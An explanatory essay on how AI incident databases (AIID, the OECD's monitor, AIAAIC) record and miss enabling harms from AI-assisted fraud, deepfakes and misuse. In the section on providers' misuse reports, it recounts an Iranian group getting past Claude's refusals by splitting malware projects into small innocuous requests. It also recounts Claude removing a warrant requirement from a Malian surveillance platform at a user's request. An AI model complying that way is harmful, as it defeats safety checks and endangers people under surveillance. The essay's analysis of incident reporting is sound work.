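# Why AI incident databases miss indirect and enabling harms

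## What AI incident databases are, and what counts as an enabling harm

An AI incident database collects records of events in which an AI system had a part in harming someone. A typical record gives the date, a short description, the system and the organisation behind it, the people harmed, and the news stories or court papers that an editor relied on. Researchers search the records for recurring harms, and journalists and policymakers use them to judge how much damage AI is doing.

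The word *incident* usually means that harm has occurred. An *AI hazard* is an event or condition involving AI that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) makes this distinction for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, and classifies near misses as hazards. Editors elsewhere count them as incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found a similar split in the new laws that require some AI companies to report incidents to the authorities.

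People often claim that AI incident databases mostly record cases where the AI malfunctioned, and miss cases where it worked and helped a person do damage. This claim is too vague to test as it stands, because the second group includes both a deepfake video reported on the evening news and a scam text that nobody knows a chatbot wrote.

### The model from aviation

The idea of collecting records of AI failures comes from older industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, that already kept shared records of their own. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) dates the idea to late 2018, when AI companies were repeating one another's mistakes and had no such record. After a plane crash, investigators examine the flight data and the human decisions, then archive their findings so that others can learn from them. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970,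 according to the AI Incident Database's page *Defining an "AI Incident"*. The archive explains only part of that decline, which also reflects decades of better safety systems and training.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, launched McGregor's project as the AI Incident Database in November 2020. Its launch post, *When AI Systems Fail*, named a second model for the database, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which gives each publicly known software flaw a single shared identifier.

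Both models start from a fault in a machine or in how it was run. The early entries fit this pattern. The AI Incident Database's *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms* mentions a passport-photo checker that read Asian applicants' eyes as closed and a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian. Engineers who find faults like these can try to fix them.

Suppose a fraud ring uses a chatbot to write its messages. The chatbot produces polite, grammatical text, as its makers intended, so an investigator who examined it might find nothing to fix. To learn anything from the case, she would have to look outside the chatbot and find out how many messages the ring sent before it had the chatbot, how many it sends now, and how many more people paid as a result.

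Aviation also has people whose job is to report and investigate. McGregor hoped that companies and governments would likewise contribute to the AI collections, but now concedes that after eight years this has mostly not happened. Liability is a large part of the reason, because a company that records exactly how its product hurt someone may be creating evidence that can be used against it in court. The collections therefore rely on news reports. Even aviation's voluntary reports do not yield totals. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that NASA, which runs one such reporting scheme, states that its reports cannot show how often a problem occurs.

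### The four main collections

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit with McGregor as executive director, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone can submit a case. Editors review it and gather all the coverage of one event under a single numbered incident. In March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, about four apiece, by the count in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). By the end of July the numbering had reached 1618, according to Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*. (The number of separate incidents may be a little lower, since editors retire duplicates.)

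Daniel Atherton, the lead editor of the AI Incident Database, does much of this work. He has 902 new incidents on its leaderboard, and anonymous contributors, who come next, have 156 in total. What Atherton looks into therefore shapes what the database holds. Reports of AI-made videos around Kosovo's election led him to read back through the local press, and at least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

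The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is much bigger and almost fully automated. An OECD expert group develops it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Event Registry, a news-monitoring platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AIM takes in the groups with AI tags, about 1,000 a day. One language model discards groups that seem unrelated to any incident or hazard, and a larger model classifies the rest as incidents or hazards. The individual articles then go through the same classification, and the majority result can override the group's label. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives the yield as around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.

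The live page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) showed about 18,935 incidents and hazards when its newest entries were dated 10 November 2026. That total includes entries that don't describe a harm that has happened. One from that day is a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, and another concerns Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged AIM with two other collections in September, kept only the AIM entries in which harm had occurred and AI had contributed, and tried to count each event once. AIM added 6,129 incidents that the other two collections didn't have.

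AIAAIC stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". The repository began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and has since become an open resource independent of government and industry, according to the OECD's profile, *AIAAIC Repository*. Its scope is wider than AIID's or AIM's because it covers algorithms and automation as well as AI, and can include public controversies. Anyone can submit a case for review. In its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC asks above all for cases of demonstrable harm, or cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash.

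AIAAIC's current size is harder to determine. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 2,872 incidents in AIID and AIAAIC together. Subtracting AIID's roughly 1,600 leaves about 1,200 that appear only in AIAAIC. AIAAIC's full total must be higher, since some events appear in both.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language-model pipeline to label AIID's records, 1,600 so far, by type of risk, cause and severity of harm. It gathers no incidents of its own. The labels fill a gap, because AIID hosts several classification schemes but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. The MIT team has spot-checked its labels but has not yet completed a systematic validation. The tracker also lacks any incidents that AIID's editors never saw, so its agreement with AIID about which harms are common is not independent confirmation.

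### Malfunction, misuse and enabling harm

Suppose a bank gives its customers a chatbot, and the fraud ring preys on those same customers.

A *malfunction* is an AI system's failure to do what its makers designed it to do or said it would do. For example, a bank's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she can recall any transfer within a week, and she loses the money she sent. *Misuse* is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, whether or not the system malfunctions. For example, scammers clone the voice of another customer's daughter and phone him to beg for cash. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts a deepfake scam like this as misuse even if the tool worked as designed.

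Those two terms concern the state of the system and the intention of its user, whereas *indirect harm* concerns how the harm reaches its victim. A harm is indirect if it occurs only through a further human decision or event after the AI's output. The customer with the wrong advice suffered an indirect harm, because she still had to make the transfer. If the bank had let the chatbot move money itself, and it had sent hers to the wrong account, the harm would have been direct. A malfunction can therefore cause harm indirectly. In a recent AIID entry in Atherton's roundup, police reportedly arrested a Florida crabber after a false facial-recognition match. If the report is right, the software made an error and officers then chose to act on it.

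*Enabling harm* is a kind of indirect harm, done by someone for whom a working AI system made the act cheaper, easier or more likely. The person or organisation that uses the AI and then does the damage is the *intervening actor*, in this case the ring.

In a hypothetical example, the ring used to write 1,000 messages a week, and one recipient in 500 paid, so there were two victims a week. With a chatbot, the same people write 10,000 messages a week. If the new messages are exactly as convincing as the old ones, 20 people now pay, 18 of them because of the chatbot. But all 20 received the same sort of message, so nobody, including the ring, can tell which two would have lost their money anyway.

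Enabling harm and misuse overlap heavily, but each can occur without the other. A debt collector might use a chatbot in good faith to pursue ten times as many people and frighten many who owe nothing, which is enabling harm without misuse. Criminals who use an AI agent to empty bank accounts are misusing it, but the harm is direct because no human decision comes between the agent's actions and the loss.

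*Diffuse harm* builds up over many people or a long time, with no single event to record. For example, after two years of fake messages from "the bank", customers might stop answering the real ones and miss genuine fraud warnings. Collections sometimes include such harms once somebody has measured them. The merged set that Allmendinger and colleagues built includes changes to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. Still, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, judge that collections built on news over-represent acute, dramatic events and under-represent slow, diffuse ones.

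### From harm to record

The main definitions do not exclude enabling harms. Perset and Aranda's definition covers harm to which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads", and they specify that using a system includes misusing it. The databases also contain many such cases. Atherton groups 27 of the 148 incidents from May to July under scams, impersonation and fraud. The OECD's monitor includes the case of Christopher Woolcott, whom a British court convicted over a fake £154 million takeover bid for an oil and gas company, with documents forged in ChatGPT. People forged documents long before ChatGPT, so this looks like an enabling harm. It was recorded because somebody had found out that he had used AI.

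The losses of the ring's victims are harder to count, because they can drop out at any of four points before anyone records them as enabling harms.

First, someone has to notice that AI played a part. The victim has a text message and the bank has a record of a payment she authorised, but neither necessarily shows how the ring wrote the text. A case missed at this stage is lost for good, because editors cannot add a case that nobody knows about, however broad their inclusion rules.

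The next step is admission, where an editor or a classifier decides whether a report qualifies for the collection. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) calls AIID's definition "eventy", meaning that it requires something to have happened. If a study found that scam losses rose as chatbots spread but described no particular case, AIID would classify it as an *issue*, its term for a hazard or pattern without a qualifying event.

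AIID's admission decision includes a causal test. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the AI. That is hard to answer when a ring was already stealing before it had a chatbot. The test is worth considering separately because a report can describe a specific event and still fail it.

The last point is coding, when an editor or a model labels a record after it has been added. Woolcott's entry on the OECD's monitor has labels for the industry, the type of harm, the affected parties, the system's degree of autonomy and its task, which was content generation. A researcher could find the entry by any of these labels, but they don't show how much ChatGPT added to what Woolcott might have done with a word processor.

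## Who notices that AI was involved in a harm

The fraud ring's victims can't tell from its texts whether a chatbot wrote them. The chatbot's *provider*, the organisation that develops it and puts it on the market, may have a log of the ring asking for those texts, but it has no record of what the victims paid. Someone would have to connect the log to the losses to show that AI played a part. Often nobody can do this unless there is a prosecution, as there was of Christopher Woolcott.

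### What victims can recognise

Some uses of AI are much easier to notice than others. The customer who heard the scammers' clone of his daughter's voice has good reason to suspect AI once he reaches her and learns that she never called. A deepfake video of a politician is also easy to notice, because the politician can deny having said the words and anyone can examine the video.

Victims rarely discover that AI wrote the text used to harm them. A customer who learns that a message from "the bank" came from a fraud ring has little reason to care whether a person or an AI wrote it. A company that loses files to a hacker may never find out whether AI wrote the malicious code. If the fraud ring used a chatbot to choose which customers to target, the victims have no evidence of that to find.

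AI can also remove the clues people used to rely on. A researcher on a study of malicious email told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI to fix typos and grammatical errors, and that this makes spam harder to detect. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers similarly using ChatGPT to write messages that might look less obviously non-native. A few recipients may find the polish suspicious, but many honest companies now send polished, AI-written email too.

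The email researchers could see more than any recipient because they had a large collection of malicious messages, including some from before ChatGPT, and could run detection software on all of them. They estimated that by April 2025 AI was writing at least 51 per cent of the spam in their collection. For *business email compromise*, in which a fraudster typically poses as an executive or supplier and asks a company to wire money, the figure was about 14 per cent.

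The OECD's monitor records this in a single entry, *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025), which its software created from news coverage of the study. The entry's summary overstates the finding as "over half of all spam and malicious emails", although the figure for one of the costliest kinds is 14 per cent. Anyone counting entries would count all of these emails as one. The individual emails aren't in the monitor, and probably couldn't be, since no journalist wrote about them one by one.

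### The FBI's first count of AI-related complaints

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes reports of online crime from the public, and in 2025 it began to label the ones that involve AI. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million. These were about 2.2 per cent of all 1,008,597 complaints and 4.3 per cent of the $20.877 billion in total losses.

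A complaint counts as AI-related if it refers to AI. FBI analysts review complaints and add labels where appropriate, but they work from what the complainant wrote. The count therefore depends on whether victims noticed AI, or thought they did, and mentioned it, so these percentages are not AI's share of online crime.

The shares for different crimes are more informative than the total:

| Type of crime | All complaints | AI-related | Share |
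|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Harassment and stalking | 21,557 | 763 | 3.5% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |

(The FBI's breakdown by crime accounts for only about 13,500 of the AI-related complaints and 768,000 of all complaints, so the shares are rough.)

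Phishing and business email compromise, at the bottom, rely mostly on ordinary-looking messages. Investment fraud, at the top, often involves fake videos of celebrities and chief executives, which a victim may later recognise as AI. One would expect this pattern if victims mostly report the AI they can see or hear.

Another possible explanation for the investment figure is that people who lost money to a fake "AI trading bot" would naturally mention AI in their complaints, even if the criminals had used none. The FBI's definition would cover those complaints, and the published figures don't show how many of the 4,356 are of this kind.

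The FBI thinks it is missing a lot of the AI use in investment fraud. AI-related investment complaints came to $632 million, against more than $8 billion for investment fraud as a whole, and the FBI takes the gap to show that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved". This doesn't follow from the two numbers, because the gap would be the same if most investment scammers had never used AI.

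Evidence that doesn't depend on victims gives the FBI's view better support. If AI wrote 14 per cent of the emails behind the business email compromise complaints, it was involved in around 3,500 cases, but only 135 complainants mentioned it. The comparison is crude because the 14 per cent figure comes from emails that a security company caught, and the emails that cost companies money are disproportionately the ones that nobody caught. Still, a 25-fold difference is hard to explain unless many complainants failed to notice that AI was involved.

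The FBI describes investment scammers using AI to generate thousands of conversations quickly, each of which looks different to its recipient. A victim sees only her own conversation, which might look human. The number of simultaneous conversations would reveal the use of AI, but she has no way of knowing it.

Some victims don't know that a crime is under way. In 2025 an FBI operation against cryptocurrency investment fraud contacted 3,780 victims, and 78 per cent of them didn't know they were being scammed, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a security trade press article. These people could hardly have reported the scammers' use of AI.

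SecureWorld calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is probably right for losses in frauds where criminals used AI, but the figure could be too high as an estimate of the losses that AI *caused*. If all 20 of the ring's weekly victims noticed the AI and complained, the AI-related total would include all 20 losses, even those of the two who would have paid anyway. The FBI reasonably counts complaints that mention AI, but that count doesn't measure how much fraud there would have been without AI.

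The FBI didn't use the label in 2023 or 2024, so there's no trend yet. If the number rises next year, it'll be hard to tell whether criminals are using AI more or victims are getting better at spotting it.

### How a checkbox produced 1.5 million AI reports

A count can also be far too high. US companies that become aware of child sexual abuse material on their services must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports with a link to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, an apparent 22-fold increase in the final year.

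About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had checked its AI training data by comparing each file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Those known images show real victims and were made without AI. In January 2026, Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had also deliberately set a loose matching threshold, which produced a high percentage of false positives, so many of the reported files may not have been abuse material.

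One reporting form had a single box marked "Generative AI". Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that companies ticked it for very different reasons. One might have found a newly generated image, another a text prompt asking for one, and Amazon had found old photographs in a training set. The reports looked alike unless the company added an explanation.

The misunderstanding lasted about six months. In July 2025 the New York Times cited 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them. The press release for a Senate bill then used the article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating. Pfefferkorn, who had interviewed NCMEC staff about the form for an earlier research report, suspected that people were misinterpreting the number, but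 couldn't learn what it meant until Bloomberg's reporters found out.

NCMEC now divides the 2025 reports as follows, in rounded minimum figures:

- 1.1 million from Amazon, with no information that police could act on
- 145,000 about users who used AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, with no text prompt in the report
- 133,000 with some AI link but too little detail to tell what it was
- 30,000 about users who uploaded a file and wrote prompts to try to generate abuse material
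- 12,000 about material that companies found in training data
- 7,000 about users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material
- 3,000 about other uses, such as exploitation through chat

Taking 7,000, or about one report in 200, as the real number would be an overcorrection. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* combines three of these groups to count more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI-made material. That total includes failed attempts, and the 133,000 unclear reports could contain more real cases. The right number depends on whether one is counting images, attempts or offenders, which a single checkbox can't distinguish.

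Companies also miss many AI-generated files. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's own staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated. Companies flagged just over 11,000 in the same period, even though the reporting form has had an option for marking individual files since October 2023. The same reporting system therefore greatly overstated AI's role in one set of files and understated it in another. NCMEC caught the understatement because trained people looked at the images. An analyst would learn much less from looking at a scam text.

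Pfefferkorn wants NCMEC to replace the single box with options that specify what AI did. NCMEC replied that it was already working on more detailed reporting, but that a better form would only help if companies filled it in. NCMEC said it saw significant improvements in Amazon's reports in early 2026.

### What AI companies disclose about misuse

AI companies can see the requests that victims can't, and some publish reports on the misuse they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes in detail how people abused its Claude models in operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. For example, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that the developers had left in the code.

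Anthropic discloses much less about the victims. Attackers linked to the same group got into systems at "an airline" that held tens of millions of passenger records. They also took more than a terabyte of data from "a technology provider", including millions of payment-card records, and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. Anthropic names neither company. It may have good reasons, since publicity can add to the damage from extortion. But an incident-database editor with a news story about an airline breach can't tell whether Anthropic is describing the same breach, and so can't add Claude to the record, even if the breach and Claude's involvement are both public knowledge.

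A count of stolen records also doesn't measure later harm to the people in them. Some of the passengers may lose money to a criminal who bought their details. Anthropic would have no obvious way of finding out, and the passengers would have no reason to suspect that Claude was involved.

The report's case from Mali is the clearest example of a provider losing sight of a harm. A person whom Anthropic believes to be an independent consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the country's state intelligence service. It was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards, and at the consultant's request Claude removed a warrant requirement from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the account, but this had no effect on the finished platform because it runs on the agency's side with local AI models. Anthropic notes that the US State Department and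 Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists, but it doesn't connect any of those cases to the platform. If officers later use a dossier to find someone, the evidence of Claude's role will be in the banned account's logs.

Even the AI use is only partly visible to providers. An Iranian group in Anthropic's report split its malware projects into small web-development requests that each looked harmless. Claude had refused nine out of ten of the group's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less reliable against these smaller ones. In another case, attackers used an access key stolen from one victim to attack other organisations for about three weeks, so the activity would have appeared under the victim's name. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers sometimes use several companies'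 models at different stages of an operation. Each company then sees only the activity on its own models. When someone runs a model on their own computer, no provider sees the activity at all.

OpenAI occasionally estimates the number of victims. In February 2026 it described a scam that used ChatGPT to write advertisements and promotional text for a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. The scammers pressed their targets to complete tasks that required large payments. OpenAI thought they had probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, as Sophia (2026) reported for Reuters. This estimate is much more useful for judging the harm than a count of banned accounts, but it doesn't separate the men ChatGPT helped to defraud from those who would have fallen for a human-written advertisement.

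In August OpenAI reported on another scam network, probably operating in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city known for its scam compounds. Criminal groups in the region lure workers with promises of ordinary jobs and trap them in debt bondage. OpenAI says it can't independently determine the circumstances of everyone involved. The intervening actor in an incident record could therefore also be a victim, and account logs alone wouldn't show whether they were.

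Influence operations are somewhat easier to assess from outside than scams, because they have to publish something, while the payments in a scam are in private bank records. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers a Russian and an Iranian operation that used fake journalists and a think tank to spread political messages, and has a section on the impact of each. Outsiders can look for the planted articles and see who shared them.

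None of these reports is a representative sample of AI misuse. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" because it chose the most notable and novel ones. A separate Anthropic analysis covers a larger group, 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. But the number of accounts is a poor measure of harm. Two linked Iranian surveillance units had 16 Claude accounts between them, while the consultant in Mali, whose platform covers most of a country's phones, was a single subscriber.

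### What reaches the news

The public databases rely mostly on news reports, so a harm that someone has noticed still has to interest a journalist. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025 and 4,743 reports about them. They warn that the news favours surprising or controversial events, and that harms nobody has yet investigated or put into words are likely to be missing. They explicitly avoid generalising from the collection to all AI incidents, which seems right.

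The 44 attempted or successful scams they found are a good illustration. Almost all involved deepfakes. In one, scammers allegedly posed as the actor Brad Pitt for 18 months, using faked selfies and messages, and persuaded a French interior decorator to send them $850,000 for Pitt's supposed kidney treatment. The story appealed to newspapers because it had a film star, a ruined marriage and pictures to print. Few of the 626 AI-related romance and confidence complaints that the FBI received in 2025 are likely to have had all three, and a fraud that used only chatbot-written messages would have had no pictures. This preference in news coverage probably contributes to the large share of deepfakes in the database as a whole.

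A dramatic allegation can also get into the database when the evidence of AI is thin. In 2023, students at a New Jersey high school reportedly shared AI-made nude images of their classmates. Police investigated, parents organised, and the case became part of a national debate about legislation, but Richards and colleagues note a lack of concrete evidence that the images existed. The allegation was alarming enough to report, and AI was part of it from the start. A case in which a debt collector quietly used a chatbot to frighten people would be less likely to get the same attention, even if it were much better documented.

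Most news stories about AI harm never reach the database. Someone has to submit them, and a handful of people, mostly current or former editors, have submitted hundreds of reports each. One of them told Richards and colleagues that the search for more articles about an incident ends when new ones stop adding anything interesting or time runs out. The researchers therefore refused to use the number of reports on an incident to measure how much attention it had received.

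Richards and colleagues found that the collection's reports were almost exclusively in English, so a scam that made headlines in Jakarta was much less likely to be included than one that made headlines in Ohio. Atherton's reading of the Kosovo press showed that this particular bias can be fixed, at least one country at a time.

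## How public databases decide what to admit

When someone submits a case to the AI Incident Database (AIID), an editor has to decide whether it describes an incident. Editors at the AI Incident Database work from a set of rules that grows as they meet difficult cases, because they saw no clear line between AI and other software on which to build a fixed definition. Atherton and McGregor published the current rules on 1 October 2026. They boil down to five questions:

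1. Is there a specific event, meaning one occurrence or a traceable series of them?
2. Does the source establish that AI was involved, even if nobody knows which system?
3. Did the AI help produce the harm?
4. Did somebody suffer more than ordinary inconvenience, or come close to it?
5. Does at least one source support the essentials?

AIID collects public allegations without requiring proof that its criteria are met, and leaves courts and regulators to judge them. McGregor and colleagues explained in 2022 that, in most cases, admission depends on whether someone is alleging that the criteria apply. This standard is easy to meet for a harm that looks or sounds like AI, but hard to meet for the fraud ring's other work, because someone still has to make the allegation.

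### A cloned voice on a recorded call

Suppose the ring calls a bank customer using a clone of his daughter's voice, and he sends the money she seems to beg for. His phone records the call. His daughter was at work all afternoon. The police tell a local newspaper that the voice was a clone, and a reader submits the article to AIID.

The editor has one call, one victim and a date. She doesn't need to know which cloning tool the ring used, and Atherton and McGregor tell her not to guess. The police statement is a credible attribution to AI, though the output of a deepfake detector might not have been enough by itself. The man would probably have hung up on a stranger, so the clone played a causal role, and he lost money. She admits the case because the article supports all of this.

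AIID would probably admit the call even if he had lost nothing. If a bank clerk had stopped the transfer, AIID would treat the call as a near harm, because someone outside the AI system had prevented an imminent loss. Atherton and McGregor use almost exactly this example. They usually wouldn't count a robot that detects its own dangerous movement and shuts down as a near harm, because the system's own safeguard worked.

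Nothing in the phone call malfunctioned, but the rules don't require a malfunction. Atherton and McGregor define misuse as intentionally using AI "to cause or facilitate harm", and "facilitate" describes most enabling harms well. They add that the AI need not be the only or even the main cause. The ring can also be recorded, because the "deployer" field covers scammers and attackers as well as companies. Allmendinger and colleagues found an incident where AIID lists a group of hackers as deployers alongside Meta, whose AI system the hackers had exploited.

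AIID already included cases of misuse before the 2026 rules. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2025), Paeth, Atherton and colleagues noted that the collection includes harms without any technical failing, such as deepfakes. They mentioned this as a problem for one of the classification schemes AIID hosts, which sorts incidents by technical cause and has no category for these harms. The claim that databases favour malfunctions therefore misdescribes AIID's written rules.

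### AI-written emails

Suppose the ring also has a chatbot write 10,000 emails a week. One recipient pays, discovers that the email wasn't from her bank, and complains to the same newspaper. She has lost as much as the man did and can also give the date.

An editor would reject her case because a well-written email doesn't establish that AI was involved. Atherton and McGregor suggest four things that would: a named system, an explicit admission, a technical description or a credible attribution. More likely, no editor would see the article, because people don't send an AI database stories that don't mention AI.

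The editor has a much stronger case for admitting the incident if the police raid the ring and a prosecutor describes its chatbot logs in court. Atherton and McGregor rank court filings among the best sources, and the logs settle whether AI was involved. Causation is still hard to show, since the ring was robbing people by email before it had a chatbot and might have robbed this woman anyway. But the editor can avoid this problem by recording the whole operation as one incident, because an operation of that size probably wouldn't have existed without the chatbot.

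The databases can therefore admit the emails, but only if a police raid turns up the evidence. For the phone call, a recording and the daughter's alibi were enough.

Suppose instead that a statistician at the bank finds that losses to email scams rose tenfold after criminals got hold of chatbots, while other fraud stayed flat. This finding would arguably be better evidence of AI's overall effect than any prosecution, because it compares losses before and after. But AIID wouldn't admit it as an incident, because it doesn't describe a specific event.

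### What the rules exclude

Atherton and McGregor list seven kinds of material that editors should presume are not incidents. Most of the list is uncontroversial:

- forecasts and thought experiments
- general criticism of a product
- model errors that never leave testing or a private draft
- security demonstrations that hurt nobody
- routine downtime
- stories in which AI is only a label, a funding goal or the destination for some data

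The remaining exclusion, the one that matters for enabling harms, covers "aggregate claims that cannot be resolved into identifiable events", unless they themselves describe a bounded episode. The bank's statistics clearly fall under it, as do most studies of how AI has changed the amount of crime, because comparing rates can show that there were extra victims but not who they were.

Editors may make exceptions, and older records suggest that they have made quite a few. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search AIID for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. The search found twelve records for 2025. Six were about individual people. A strict editor might have rejected the other six, of which three were about safety tests and three were what the researchers call composite narratives, one of them based on a warning from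 the American Psychological Association.

Those composite records distorted the count. The twelve records covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms, of which the six individual cases were a tiny share. The same search for 2024 had found two records and two people, but the difference does not show that the harm grew at least 5,000-fold in a year.

### Why editors want events

One reason to admit only specific events is that people can count them, as the self-harm figures illustrate. Two articles about the same phone call describe one incident, and a later lawsuit about the call belongs to that incident too. An editor can't group two studies of rising fraud this way, because she doesn't know how many victims they have in common.

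The other reason to require an event is that people can check it. If a record gives a date, a place and a victim, a stranger can look them up and find out whether the record is right. Requiring an event also spares editors from having to decide every political argument about AI. In 2022 McGregor and colleagues had at least nine reports about Israeli security forces using facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints. They held the reports back until someone could point to a Palestinian whom the software had misidentified. Then, they wrote, they could "objectively" add all the reports to a new incident.

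A misidentification is a malfunction. Software that recognised everyone perfectly might help the people running the checkpoints much more, but it would never produce the misidentification that the editors were waiting for. They could still have recorded a specific detention that followed a correct match, if they had learned of one. But malfunctions tend to produce datable events, whereas the effects of a system that works smoothly are hard to distinguish from what its users were already doing. Requiring an event therefore favours malfunctions, even though the definition doesn't call for this.

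McGregor and colleagues recognized part of this problem. They considered treating the system's existence as a violation of Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. But the checkpoints' human operators might do similar harm without the software, so the case might fail AIID's causal test.

### Issues, variants and campaigns

AIID has three ways to keep material that doesn't fit the model of one event and one record.

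Editors created the *issues* category because, by 2022, the review queue had filled up with reports they thought worth keeping but couldn't accept as incidents. They refused one article, about the risk of deepfakes in internet relationships, because it lacked a specific example. They borrowed the solution from computer security, which keeps known weaknesses in software separate from actual break-ins. Readers can now search issues and incidents together, so an AIID user could find the bank's statistics.

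AIID doesn't count issues as incidents, however, and the category mixes harms that haven't occurred with harms that have occurred but haven't been traced to AI. AIID defines an issue as an alleged harm or near harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". A paper on how to fool a self-driving car with stickers on a stop sign is an issue because the harm hasn't occurred. The bank's fraud statistics are also an issue, but its customers have already lost their money, and the statistics just don't identify which losses were due to AI. Paeth and colleagues expect AIID to align its issues with the OECD's hazards. That would suit the stop sign paper, but it would be a mistake for the fraud statistics because it would label real losses as potential ones.

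The deepfake article also shows why issues are more useful for documenting some enabling harms than others. Specific examples of deepfake romance scams soon turned up, including one about Brad Pitt's supposed kidney treatment, and AIID could record them as incidents. The same is unlikely to happen with AI-written text, because victims are no more able to recognise it now than they were in 2022.

A *variant* is a separate event that involves the same AI system as a known incident, with similar causes and similar harm. McGregor and colleagues wanted variants partly to save labour, because every full record takes an editor's time and a popular chatbot can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. They also hoped to collect inputs that had led to harm, so that developers could test new systems on them. This is a good idea for faults, but a developer who reran the ring's requests would get a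 polite email about a bank account, and couldn't tell from the email whether a bank or a thief had asked for it.

Editors also need to know which AI systems were involved to classify one case as a variant of another. If a second ring does what the first one did and nobody can identify both rings' chatbots, Atherton and McGregor advise editors to mark the cases only as related.

Campaign records cover enabling harms much better. An editor can treat a coordinated operation as one incident if the source presents it as a bounded whole, with the same people, tools, targets and purpose. For influence operations, Atherton and McGregor explicitly accept cases in which AI materially helped to "create, adapt, translate, target, distribute, or operationally support" deceptive content. Readers can't tell from a finished article that AI translated it or chose its audience, but the case qualifies if a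 provider's misuse report documents AI's role and its link to a harm.

Campaign records don't capture scale. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create a separate record for every post, transaction or target, so the ring's 10,000 emails and 20 victims a week count as one incident, as does the single phone call. An analyst who counts records will think the two did equal harm.

An episode within a campaign can have its own record if it has a distinguishing detail, such as its own victim or date, and enough evidence behind it. This favours visible material. Paeth and colleagues describe AIID's single records for long-running Russian disinformation efforts, including one in Latin America, and contrast them with a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady. Reporters had covered the deepfake well enough for it to have its own record. Few individual pieces of machine-written text will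 get that sort of coverage.

### Cases that don't fit the format

Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that some harms are hard to fit into records. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children ended up in foster care, and the government resigned. It is unclear when the algorithm became part of the process or when the harm ended. An editor could justify one record for the scandal or one for every family. AIID has a single entry, so in a simple count, one of the worst known cases of algorithmic harm has the same weight as a misread stop sign.

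Harms to society as a whole are even harder to assess. AIID has an entry on YouTube's recommendation system, which allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election. Paeth and colleagues aren't sure that any individual viewer suffered direct harm, but think AIID should include such cases and take a broader view of them.

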